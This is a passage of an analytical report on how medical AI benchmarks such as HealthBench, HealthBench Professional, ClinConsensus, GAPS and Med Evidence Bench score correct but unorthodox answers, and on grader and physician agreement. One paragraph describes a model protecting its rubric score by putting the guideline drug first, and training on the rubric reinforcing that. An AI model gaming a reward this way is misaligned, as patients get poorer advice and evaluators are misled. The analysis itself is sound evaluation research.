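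Similar means can also hide disagreement about individual answers. The grader's scores were within one point of the experts' for 95.6% of the Thai answers, 88.9% of the Chinese and 64.4% of the Japanese. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.77 for Thai, 0.56 for Chinese and 0.11 for Japanese. Chen and colleagues conclude that the grader cannot simply replace human experts. None of these comparisons covers unorthodox answers separately, though a grader and an expert might differ most on those.

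The results for each model combine all five scores. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 4.31 in the six languages with the most training text and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 3.93 in both groups. The other eight models scored much lower in Swahili and Zulu, mostly alongside problems with terminology and fluency. Readers can't tell from the combined scores which model departed from medical consensus most often, or whether it was right to do so.

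### One ulcer answer in three formats

If a model in 1986 had given the correct but unorthodox advice to treat a stomach ulcer with antibiotics, its score would have depended on the response format as well as the rater.

A rater who thought the matter settled would have chosen "opposed" on the form that Singhal and colleagues used for Med-PaLM. One who had read Marshall and Warren's reports might have chosen "no clear consensus". Both ratings lower the headline score equally, but the full results list them separately. After 1994, an evaluator could have gone back to the answers marked "opposed" and checked whether any had proved correct.

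An answer's result in a comparison depends on the answer it is compared with. The antibiotic advice would probably have lost to a standard recommendation of acid-reducing drugs, but it might have beaten an answer that blamed stress and offered no treatment. If both answers recommended antibiotics, the clearer or longer one would probably have won. A rater who considered the question open could only have declared a tie, as they would for two equally good textbook answers. Reviewing the losing answers after 1994 would have been much less useful, since most would have lost for ordinary reasons such as leaving something out.

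On HealMed's scale, the same answer could have received a 1, a 2 or a 3. The midpoint, 3, is the hardest score to interpret because it covers both unclear consensus and weak support. A grader might give a 3 to a sound answer on a disputed question and also to a vague answer on a settled one. Averaging adds to the problem because a model that always scores 3 has the same mean as one that scores 5 on half its answers and 1 on the other half, although the second model may be giving dangerous advice.

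A more careful version of the ulcer answer also doesn't fit the scale, which has no level for an answer that departs from consensus and says so. This version could have explained that most doctors prescribed acid-reducing drugs, that early studies pointed to a bacterium, and that the evidence was still limited. The description of a 3 would no longer apply, because the answer makes both the consensus and the uncertainty clear. But it wouldn't qualify for a 4 or a 5 either, because it still recommends something the field rejects.

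Evaluators could avoid some of this confusion by having physicians decide, before they read any answers, whether the field has a settled position on each question, so that an unsettled question has the same label for every model. In 1986, though, physicians would probably have labelled the ulcer question as settled. To give the antibiotic answer any credit, evaluators would also have needed a separate score for its evidence from someone who had read Marshall and Warren's papers.

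## HealthBench: criteria written and approved by physicians

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark that has a separate rubric for each conversation instead of one overall question about consensus. A rubric could give an unorthodox answer credit for its evidence, but only if physicians had written a criterion for this before the tested model replied.

HealthBench has 5,000 simulated conversations between an AI model and a clinician or a member of the public. OpenAI describes the task as giving the best possible response to the user's last message (quoted in HLTH, 2025). Language models generated most of the conversations, according to Zheng and colleagues, and some prompts came from search queries or from deliberate attempts to make models fail. OpenAI had 262 physicians from 60 countries write the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

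Each criterion describes something an answer should or should not do and carries between −10 and +10 points. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark, about 33% of the criteria concern medical accuracy. Another 39% concern completeness and 16% attention to context, while the rest cover communication and following instructions.

### From criteria to a score

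An automated grader, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. It then does the same for the next one. The score for the answer is

points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points available

Penalties reduce the numerator of an answer's score but not the denominator. A perfect answer scores 100%, and an answer that meets only negative criteria scores below zero. The benchmark score is the mean over all conversations, with a negative mean counted as zero.

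Scores from different graders are not safely comparable, even when the criteria are identical, because the choice of grader affects the result. Inspect Evals uses a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, as its default grader. With that grader, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22%, compared with 16% in OpenAI's paper, while GPT-4o scored 32% in both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results for several recent models. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the 34 consensus criteria.

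| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 |

These scores include an adjustment for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. The adjustment does not change the score of a 2,000-character answer. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, and each 500 characters below 2,000 raises it by the same amount.

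Progress on the full benchmark has been slow since 2025. In an earlier OpenAI comparison without the adjustment, GPT-4o scored 32.0 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 59.8. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9, although differences in answer length make that comparison uncertain. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistent grading hides any further improvement. For the strongest models, it recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test built on clinicians' questions. Other researchers have compared that test's criteria with guidelines.

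### An off-label answer under a rubric

The rubric below is invented. A patient with a chronic condition asks about treatment, and the guideline recommends a particular drug as the first choice. One answer follows the guideline. The other recommends an off-label drug (one that regulators have approved for a different condition), cites two good trials, and explains why the usual drug does not suit this patient. Suppose the second answer is right.

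| Criterion | Points | Orthodox answer | Off-label answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the guideline's first-line drug | +7 | 7 | 0 |
| Asks about kidney function | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arranges follow-up | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommends a drug not approved for the condition | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total out of 15 | | 15 (100%) | 2 (13%) |

The off-label answer is penalized twice for the same decision, since it misses the 7 points for the usual drug and loses another 6 for the drug it recommends. A careless answer that only names the first-line drug would score 7 out of 15, or 47%. That is more than three times the score of the careful off-label answer, although prescribing without checking kidney function can be dangerous.

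The answer earns no points for the two trials because no criterion covers them. A clinician using the Med-PaLM form could weigh the reasons before choosing an option. HealthBench's grader considers one criterion at a time, so it cannot take account of a good argument elsewhere in the answer and waive a penalty. The grader would be correct that the answer recommends an unapproved drug, and its other verdicts in the example are also accurate, but the right answer still scores far below a careless one.

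Explaining the departure may even lower the score. If describing the two trials adds 500 characters to an answer that is already 2,000 characters long, OpenAI's length adjustment subtracts about 3 points.

Physicians could add 4 points to the rubric for explaining the evidence behind any departure from the guideline. The off-label answer would then score 6 out of 19, or 32%. But the orthodox answer has no departure to explain, so it would drop to 79% unless the grader counted an inapplicable criterion as met. A better change would be to give the 7 points to any drug whose evidence suits this patient and limit the penalty to drugs without good evidence. The off-label answer would then score 100%, while the orthodox answer, whose drug does not suit this patient, would fall to 8 out of 15, or 53%. However, someone would have to assess the evidence for each drug, and avoiding that work is one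 of the main reasons for scoring against consensus.

A model could also protect its score by recommending the first-line drug and mentioning the off-label one as something to discuss with a specialist. This would earn 15 points if the grader did not treat the mention as a recommendation, and 9 if it did. That would be sensible advice for many patients, but for this one it puts the better drug second. A developer who used the rubric as a training reward would train the model to do the same.

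The effect on a model's overall score would be small. If a model gave correct off-label answers in 50 of the 5,000 conversations and lost 87 points on each, its mean would fall by less than 0.9 points. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.3 points. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily mistake this drop for a sign that the model's medical answers were slightly worse.

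### Where the criteria come from

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company now develops its health rubrics. Physicians review example answers, describe ideal behaviour and point out failures, and researchers turn this feedback into criteria. The physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June 2026.

This process works well for recurring faults, such as missing a warning sign or sounding too confident. It works less well for a sound treatment that no reviewer has considered, because nobody will have written a criterion in its favour, while a general penalty for unapproved drugs may still apply. OpenAI reduces this risk by using physicians from 26 specialties, but the rubric could still omit a treatment that most specialists reject.

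Written criteria have an advantage over a rating on a scale because anyone can read them to find out why an answer lost points. If later trials supported the off-label drug in the example, an evaluator could change two criteria and rescore the old answers, whereas with Med-PaLM's ratings, clinicians would have to repeat their work. An outside researcher interviewed in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* considered physician-written rubrics a very good way to evaluate models and also welcomed the open release of the data.

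An automated grader may also mistake new evidence in an early answer for fabrication. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so it cannot have learned about a trial published in 2026, and it cannot independently check an answer's description of that trial. Inspect Evals' illustrative rubric for a woman about to start insulin includes an 8-point penalty for fabricated clinical information. A grader might apply a similar penalty to an accurate report of a trial absent from its training data.

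### The 34 consensus criteria

HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 of the conversations. Most rubrics in the full benchmark contain criteria that one physician wrote for one conversation, but each of the 34 consensus criteria applies to many conversations. They cover behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care, asking for missing information and expressing suitable uncertainty.

A criterion counted for a conversation only if several physicians approved it as relevant. Kaul and Khurshid point out that no such consensus determined whether a given answer met the criterion. Physicians can also approve a criterion without agreeing on a medical fact, such as which drug works best.

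The wording of the criteria supports this reading. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify each requirement in the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. A normative requirement expresses a judgement about what a good answer should do. Each model classified between 71% and 91% of the requirements as normative. The models agreed only moderately on individual requirements, so the exact share is uncertain.

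An unorthodox answer may therefore score higher on HealthBench Consensus than on a rubric written for the specific conversation. In the invented example, the off-label answer asks about kidney function, which would satisfy a general criterion on missing information, but no general criterion would mention the drug the guideline recommends. Despite its name, HealthBench Consensus probably depends less than the full benchmark on what the field accepts about particular treatments.

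The main exception is a criterion on factual accuracy. Kaul and Khurshid give its wording as "this answer contains no factually incorrect information". The criterion does not list the relevant facts, so the grader has to rely on its own knowledge. If the grader judges the off-label drug ineffective, it may mark the whole answer as inaccurate.

Scores on HealthBench Consensus are now so high that they hardly distinguish between models. The five models in the system card for GPT-6 Astra all scored between 95.1 and 95.6. A model that scores 95 nearly always does what physicians want in these recurring situations, but it could still recommend the wrong drug in many of the conversations if the grader did not recognise the error.

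### Credit for admitting uncertainty

HealthBench has 1,071 conversations, about a fifth of its total, that test how a model responds under uncertainty. Physicians labeled some conversations in HealthBench Consensus as having reducible uncertainty, irreducible uncertainty, or none. Reducible uncertainty could be removed with more information, as when someone describes a rash without saying which medicines they take. Irreducible uncertainty remains even with full information because medicine has no clear answer.

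These labels make it possible to judge whether hedging, the use of cautious language, suits the case. An answer should hedge when the evidence is unsettled and be direct when it is settled. OpenAI describes the goal as explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence.

In the earlier example of a healthy man of 60 who asks whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer, physicians would probably label the uncertainty as irreducible. An answer that describes the conflicting trials and explains how his own preferences matter should earn credit for hedging, while one that firmly tells him to have the test should not. HealthBench can award points for the same hedging that could have made the first answer a failure in Med-PaLM's headline figure.

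This helps answers that physicians disagree about more than correct answers they don't yet accept, because the physicians have to recognise that the question is open. A model that cautiously suggested in 1986 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers could have lost points for expressing doubt about a question the panel considered settled.

Hedging also does not cancel other penalties. If the off-label answer in the invented example included the caveat that its evidence came from only two trials, it might earn a few points for candour, but it would still be 13 points behind on the choice of drug.

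### ClinConsensus: equal criteria and a minimum

ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, combines criteria differently. Each case has 30 criteria of equal weight and no penalties. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit, and one that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least 10, gets (*s* − 9)/21 of the full score. If an orthodox answer met 22 criteria and an off-label answer met all of these except the two about the choice of drug, they would score 62% and 52%. That 10-point gap is much smaller than the 87-point gap in the invented HealthBench example. Near the minimum, the same two criteria could decide whether an answer gets any credit, since one that meets 11 gets some and one that meets 9 gets none. In the published results, GPT-5.2 did best, meeting 52.1% of criteria but scoring only 32.9%. Physicians drew ideas for each case from a bank of 73 general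 criteria. One of these favours answers that separate guideline recommendations, expert consensus, research evidence and the model's own inferences, which would suit a carefully argued unorthodox answer. But others oppose unverified alternative therapies, give Chinese guidelines priority and rule out drugs that China's regulator has not approved.

### How often physicians disagreed about the same answer

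OpenAI also released the judgements that physicians made when it tested the automated grader. Each judgement records whether one physician thought an answer met one of the 34 consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 judgements, which came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the met or not-met labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians who are consistently strict or lenient therefore contribute little to the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

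The figure of 81.8% is easy to misread as the share of variance that comes from disagreement. It also includes the ordinary fact that some answers meet a criterion and others do not. A rough calculation can separate the two. If a label is 1 for met and 0 for not met, the average variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree:

0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11

The total variance of the labels is about 0.18, so disagreement makes up roughly 61% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% due to physicians' strictness leaves about 58 percentage points of case-specific disagreement. The other 23 or so points in the 81.8% come from differences between answers that the physicians did not dispute.

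Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled where physicians disagreed. Which criterion they were judging explained only 4% to 7% of the variation, which suggests that rewriting a few bad criteria would not help much. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Physicians who seemed to be judging within their own specialty did not disagree less often, although this was a weak test because specialties had to be inferred from the kinds of case each physician graded.

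The labels for uncertainty gave a clearer result. Among 8,526 cases with such labels, the disagreement rates were:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about two and a half, compared with cases without uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio was 0.82 to 1.25). The uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

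The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, on questions the panel had already identified as ambiguous. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they agree about medicine when the evidence is unsettled. Two physicians with opposite views on prostate screening could easily agree that an answer mentions the controversy. The result is encouraging for the grading of answers that acknowledge a recognised dispute, but it gives little information about answers that challenge something the panel considers settled.

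The small number of raters also limits the analysis. Two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every disagreement is a tie. Suppose one physician accepts an unorthodox answer because she has read a recent trial, and the other rejects it because he has not. The data would show that they disagreed, but not which of them was better informed. Adding three more physicians would break the tie, but the majority would be wrong if none of them had read the trial.

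No physician judged the same case twice, either. Some disagreements may be lasting differences of opinion, while others may depend on the rater's attention that day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### The same agreement with very different accuracy

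OpenAI used these judgements to argue that GPT-4.1 is good enough to replace physicians as the grader, because it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid question this inference. They examined the 5,105 cases graded on the factual accuracy criterion, each with a verdict from GPT-4.1 and exactly two physicians. A "yes" means the answer contains no factual errors.

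Kaul and Khurshid had no outside source to establish which verdicts were right, so they considered two scenarios. Both assume that a verdict is correct when the grader and the two physicians all agree. In the low scenario the grader is wrong in every other case, and in the high scenario it is always right.

| Grader | Two physicians | Cases | Grader right, low scenario | Grader right, high scenario |
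|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 3,175 | 3,175 | 3,175 |
| Yes | Split | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Yes | Both no | 246 | 0 | 246 |
| No | Both yes | 221 | 0 | 221 |
| No | Split | 208 | 0 | 208 |
| No | Both no | 205 | 205 | 205 |
| Total | | 5,105 | 3,380 (66.2%) | 5,105 (100%) |

In both scenarios, the two physicians gave the same verdict in 75.4% of cases, and the grader matched an individual physician's verdict 78.5% of the time. The grader would be 66.2% accurate in the low scenario, where the physicians would average 87.7%, and 100% accurate in the high scenario, where they would average 78.5%. The data therefore do not show whether the grader or the average physician is more accurate.

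Neither extreme is likely. A more moderate assumption is that two physicians who agree are always right, and that the grader is right in half of the cases where they split. The grader would then be right 78.5% of the time and the physicians 87.7%. But this estimate assumes that agreement between physicians is a reliable sign of the truth, which the comparison was supposed to help establish.

The table also shows that the grader is more lenient than the physicians. It found no factual errors in 87.6% of the answers, compared with 78.8% for individual physicians. It found none in 246 of the 451 cases where both physicians found an error. A grader that passed every answer would match physicians' verdicts 78.8% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did.

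OpenAI avoids part of this problem by reporting macro-F1, which gives equal weight to success on "yes" and "no" verdicts. A grader that always gives a "yes" verdict scores about 0.44 on these 5,105 cases. GPT-4.1 scores about 0.62, close to the 0.63 that physicians achieve when one physician's verdicts serve as the standard for the other's. Across all 34 criteria, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 is 0.709. These scores show that the grader does more than pick the more common label, but they still compare its opinions with physicians' opinions.

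The assumption that three matching verdicts are correct matters most for unorthodox answers. If the grader and both physicians learned the same mistaken view, they could all reject a correct answer, and both scenarios would count that as a success. The grader's true accuracy could therefore be below the low scenario's 66.2%. If 5% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, that figure would fall to 62.9%, while the grader's agreement with the physicians would stay the same. Some of the 205 answers that all three rejected may have been correct, but finding them would require evidence from outside the data set, such as clinical trial results.

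## HealthBench Professional: physicians' criteria checked against guidelines

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical professionals. Clinicians started all 525 of the benchmark's conversations, and physicians wrote its 1,135 criteria. OpenAI uses the benchmark alongside HealthBench to measure ChatGPT's progress in health. Kaul and Khurshid searched guidelines and similar documents for a passage that supports each criterion. Their counts give some idea of how often physicians' criteria go beyond guidelines or contradict them.

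### How physicians wrote and reviewed the criteria

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, describes three stages in producing each example. One physician created the conversation, wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. A second physician checked that the case was realistic and difficult and that the rubric was sound. A final adjudication resolved ambiguities and confirmed clinical accuracy. At least three physicians therefore handled every example, whereas most criteria in the original HealthBench came from one physician. OpenAI selected the 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates, with help from 190 physicians in 50 countries.

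About half of the conversations are consultations on diagnosis or treatment. Roughly a quarter involve writing, such as clinical notes, and most of the rest are research questions. About a third of the examples come from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so scores are lower than they would be for typical use.

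The scoring resembles HealthBench's, but the automated grader is the newer GPT-5.4. The rubrics average 2.2 criteria per conversation, compared with a median of 11 in HealthBench, so a single criterion about the choice of treatment can determine most of the score.

At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians scored 43.7 answering questions in their own specialties, with internet access and no time limit but without AI.

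*InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 newer models on five medical benchmarks. It rejected the original HealthBench because it did not separate the models well enough, but kept HealthBench Professional. On that benchmark, the ten models ranked highest overall all scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment (median 53.0) than on assessment and diagnosis (median 59.1). GPT-6 Astra scored highest on treatment, with 63.3. These scores do not show whether models lost any points for justified departures from a guideline.

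### Looking for a passage behind each criterion

Kaul and Khurshid first used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to identify the criteria that did not concern clinical facts or decisions, and checked all 150 it found by hand. They then ran the same model as a multi-step agent to look for a guideline or other authoritative document on each remaining criterion. A criterion counted as supported only if the agent found a verbatim passage that backed it. They also inspected these results by hand.

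| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The document has no information on it | 67 | 6.8% |
| The document contradicts it | 28 | 2.8% |
| The document reports a gap in the evidence or no consensus | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical | 150 | – |

The share of supported criteria is

881 ÷ (1,135 − 150) = 881 ÷ 985 ≈ 89%

Kaul and Khurshid claimed only 86% because they assumed that at most 3% of the classifications were wrong. Three per cent of the 985 criteria is about 30. If all 30 errors inflated the count of 881, the correct count would be 851, or 86.4% of the criteria.

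The "not clinical" group includes requests for missing information, which many physicians would consider clinical. Even if all 150 criteria in that group counted as clinical and unsupported, the share of supported criteria would still be 78%.

The counts for the small categories are much less certain, because an error rate of 3% would affect about 30 criteria, more than the 28 classed as contradicting a guideline. That group matters most for unorthodox answers, because it may include criteria that give credit for departing from a guideline. It may also include physicians' mistakes, advice from another country's guideline and passages that the agent misread, and the total alone doesn't show how many there are of each.

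If the counts are about right, guidelines supported 881 of the physicians' criteria and contradicted 28, an agreement rate of 97%. The criteria will therefore seldom reward an answer that departs from a guideline.

A criterion can also have a supporting passage and still be wrong for the patient. If a guideline recommends a drug for adults with a certain condition, the agent could count a criterion that calls for the drug as supported even when the patient's kidneys cannot tolerate it.

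### Do physicians fall back on documents when they grade?

Kaul and Khurshid contrast their 86% with studies of actual practice, which generally find that 55% to 60% of care follows guidelines. They cite McGlynn and colleagues (2003) for the United States and Runciman and colleagues (2012) for Australia. They suggest that physicians given an abstract grading task may defer to documents instead of drawing on everything they know. If so, a benchmark built on physicians' judgement would mostly reflect guidelines and leave out the experience that leads physicians to depart from them.

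Labelling errors could not explain the gap. About 290 of the 881 positive classifications would have to be wrong for the share of supported criteria to fall to 60%.

The two percentages measure different things, however. The tracing measures how often guidelines support what physicians wrote, while studies of practice measure how often patients receive what guidelines recommend. Suppose a guideline makes ten recommendations for a condition and a physician follows six of them. A study of her practice would report 60% adherence. If she then wrote two criteria based on those six, the tracing would report 100% support. The higher figure would not mean that she had deferred to the guideline when writing the criteria.

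Physicians often leave things out even when they have time and documents. Their answers scored only 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, against criteria that other physicians wrote. In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met about a third of the criteria. In both cases, physicians asked for more than their colleagues delivered. A similar difference between stating a standard and meeting it could account for much of the gap between 86% and 60%. In a clinic, patients also refuse treatment, cannot afford it or leave before the physician has covered everything.

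The review process offers another explanation. A criterion based on one physician's experience has to pass two further stages, and it is more likely to be removed because reviewers can more easily confirm a criterion that a guideline supports. Red teaming could have a similar effect, since physicians can most easily show that a model has failed where a guideline settles the matter.

Guidelines also cover a great deal of ordinary medicine. A physician may write a criterion from memory about checking kidney function before prescribing a certain drug, and an agent with access to many documents will probably find a passage that agrees. Tracing a criterion to a matching document therefore does not show that the criterion came from it.

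Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that physicians sometimes depart from guidelines because their training is outdated or they lack knowledge. To support their own view, they cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. This may reflect more personal and careful treatment, as Kaul and Khurshid suggest, but physicians may also be more casual with family.

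Their inference is plausible, but the gap between the two percentages is weak evidence for it. A better test would trace the clinical statements in the answers that physicians wrote for the benchmark in the same way. If about 86% of those statements also had support, writing criteria would not make physicians rely on documents any more than answering questions does. A much lower share would strengthen Kaul and Khurshid's case.

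### The opposite complaint: too much individual opinion

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, had criticised the original HealthBench for nearly the opposite reason. They argued that it relies on expert opinion instead of high-quality clinical evidence, which risks turning regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into a standard. They consider the problem worse in low- and middle-income countries, where the guidelines that apply may differ from those the physicians know. They also found that HealthBench has few questions on neglected tropical diseases.

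Mutisya and colleagues propose tying criteria to version-controlled guidelines and recording the exact edition each criterion comes from. The guidelines would include systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. They want to use these criteria to train models as well as test them, rewarding models for following well-supported recommendations.

They also propose weighting scores by the strength of the evidence, which could help some unorthodox answers. In the invented HealthBench example, the off-label answer scored 13% because it missed 7 points for the guideline's drug and lost 6 for its own. If an evaluator halved the points for both criteria because the evidence behind them was of low certainty, the off-label answer would earn 8 points and lose 3, leaving 5 out of 11.5, or 43%. The orthodox answer would still score 100%.

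The weighting would change nothing if the evidence were of high certainty, even for a patient whom the guideline's drug does not suit. The proposal's "contextual override logic" would presumably allow a patient's circumstances to set a recommendation aside. Mutisya and colleagues also want to feed delayed outcomes back into the system. This part of the proposal could most directly reveal that a guideline is wrong, since the other parts take the guideline as the standard.

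Kaul and Khurshid's tracing only partly answers the complaint by Mutisya and colleagues. If physicians' personal habits had strongly shaped the criteria in HealthBench Professional, many criteria would lack support or contradict a guideline, but only 95 of the 985 did. However, HealthBench Professional had more review and far fewer criteria than the original HealthBench, which Mutisya and colleagues criticised, so the finding that 86% of criteria had support may not apply to the original.

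Tracing criteria to guidelines also doesn't resolve the regional complaint. A criterion that matches an American guideline counts as supported even if the patient lives in Kenya and Kenya's national guideline differs. The benchmarks in *InclusionMed* have 1,034 tasks, about half of them from HealthBench Professional. The collaboration could identify a country or region for 338 of the tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

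A rubric also reflects its writer's opinion, even when a guideline passage supports every criterion. The physician writing it chooses which two or three statements from a long guideline become criteria, and whether each is worth 3 points or 10. Two physicians could write rubrics from the same guideline that rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### GAPS: criteria generated from one lung cancer guideline

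Some evaluators have built benchmarks with traceable criteria. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guideline on non-small cell lung cancer. They collected the works it cites, the works those cite, and one further layer of citations. Then they froze the collection, so nothing published after the guideline could enter.

An AI agent wrote the criteria from this material. For each question, it specified the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome of interest. It searched guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials, and finally weaker sources. It summarised what it found, noted how certain the evidence was, and turned the summary into criteria with citations. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

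The questions have four levels. The first two cover facts and explanations, the third requires a decision that the evidence fully supports, and the fourth requires a decision that the evidence only partly supports. One fourth-level example is how to manage small lung nodules during pregnancy, for which there is no direct recommendation. GPT-5 scored 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.45 on the four levels, and the other four models scored below 0.35 on the fourth. The fourth level has only seven questions, so its scores are rough estimates.

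The fourth level gives a model limited room to reason beyond the guideline. Chen and colleagues excluded cases for which they found no adequate evidence in the collection. They also defined a penalty category called "deviation from best practice", such as recommending a second-line treatment when a first-line one is clearly indicated. A correct answer based on a trial newer than the guideline could easily fall into this category, because the agent that wrote the criteria had no access to the trial.

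Another part of the test makes this more likely. Chen and colleagues added false premises to the questions, in some cases by stating the opposite of a criterion, and kept the rubric unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on third-level questions fell from 0.62 to 0.33. This is useful for testing whether a model accepts misinformation. But if a clinician truthfully reported that a new trial had overturned the recommendation, that report would also contradict the criterion, and the model would score higher under the rubric for rejecting it.

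### Med Evidence Bench: from criterion to source passage

Med Evidence Bench, from November 2026, comes closer to what Mutisya and colleagues had in mind. Fourteen Chinese clinicians worked on its 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. According to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, every criterion that makes a medical claim is linked to the supporting passage in a particular version of a document. The record also includes details such as the patients the passage applies to, the region, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation.

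An AI agent compared each criterion with a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents, and classified it as verified, lacking evidence or not applicable to the case. Physicians reviewed every finding and revised the criteria until each had complete and applicable support. This addresses the weakness in HealthBench Professional's tracing, where a passage could support a criterion in general but not for the patient in question.

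Ten models took the test, which has three levels:

| Level | What the model receives | Items | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | A clear clinical question with the information needed to answer it | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | A full laboratory report, without a stated clinical problem | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

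Every model scored almost perfectly on knowledge of the guidelines, but none earned half of the points on the real-world scenarios. The levels differ in format and in what the criteria reward, so the drop in scores does not reflect difficulty alone.

Part of it comes from a requirement to name sources. In the real-world scenarios, models averaged only 0.165 on "evidence matching", which required an answer to state the relevant rule and name a document that supports it. The prompts had asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. Models averaged 0.366 on applying the evidence to the patient.

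The documents were mostly Chinese, and the benchmark's developers acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. This is a mild form of the regional-answer problem, since the advice may be the same and only the source differs.

An answer that conflicts with key evidence can lose many more points. Med Evidence Bench lists safety-critical errors for its open-ended items, and an answer that makes any of them gets no points for the whole item. If the list for the invented off-label case included recommending an unapproved drug, the answer would get 0.

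Even when a criterion is linked to a passage, physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Three physicians and the automated grader judged 1,296 criteria for answers from one model. Overall, the grader agreed well with the physicians' majority vote (macro-F1 0.930). The physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, with kappa for individual physicians ranging from 0.48 to 0.69, even though they all had the same criteria.

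### What a traceable criterion changes for an unorthodox answer

If the off-label answer loses points under an ordinary rubric, a reader sees only that a physician wanted a different drug. With a traceable criterion, the reader can find the guideline passage behind that preference, and the record may show why the answer and the guideline differ. If the guideline is old, the answer may be early. If it describes patients unlike this one, the answer may be patient-specific, and if it comes from a foreign health authority, the answer may be regional. A low certainty rating suggests that the question may be contested.

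The score stays the same in all these cases because the answer still recommends a different drug. Med Evidence Bench stores the certainty of the evidence and uses it to word the criteria, but the points depend on clinical importance and possible harm. The visible reason could change the mark only if someone reviewed the answers that lost points and had the authority to overrule the criterion.

Requiring criteria to be traceable to a source could even remove some of the credit that unorthodox answers now receive. Med Evidence Bench includes a medical claim only if a document supports it. Under the same rule, HealthBench Professional would lose the 67 criteria that the guideline did not address and the 28 that contradicted it. Many of these may be mistakes, and removing those would make the benchmark more reliable. But the rule would also remove any criterion that rewarded a physician's well-founded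 departure from a guideline.

The links are most clearly useful when a guideline changes, because they show which criteria an evaluator needs to correct before rescoring old answers. An answer that lost points for being ahead of the old guideline could then regain them. Med Evidence Bench has not yet tested this across successive editions. The links also can't show that a criterion is wrong until the new edition appears, which may be years after the decisive trial.

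## Two case reports in which an unorthodox treatment worked

An up-to-date document can also mislead an evaluator if it doesn't cover the patient in question. Kaul and Khurshid give two examples, each from a published case report. Both patients improved on treatments suited to them in particular. One treatment was off-label, and the other was nearly the opposite of what a guideline-directed AI answer recommended.

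### Ivacaftor for a patient without cystic fibrosis

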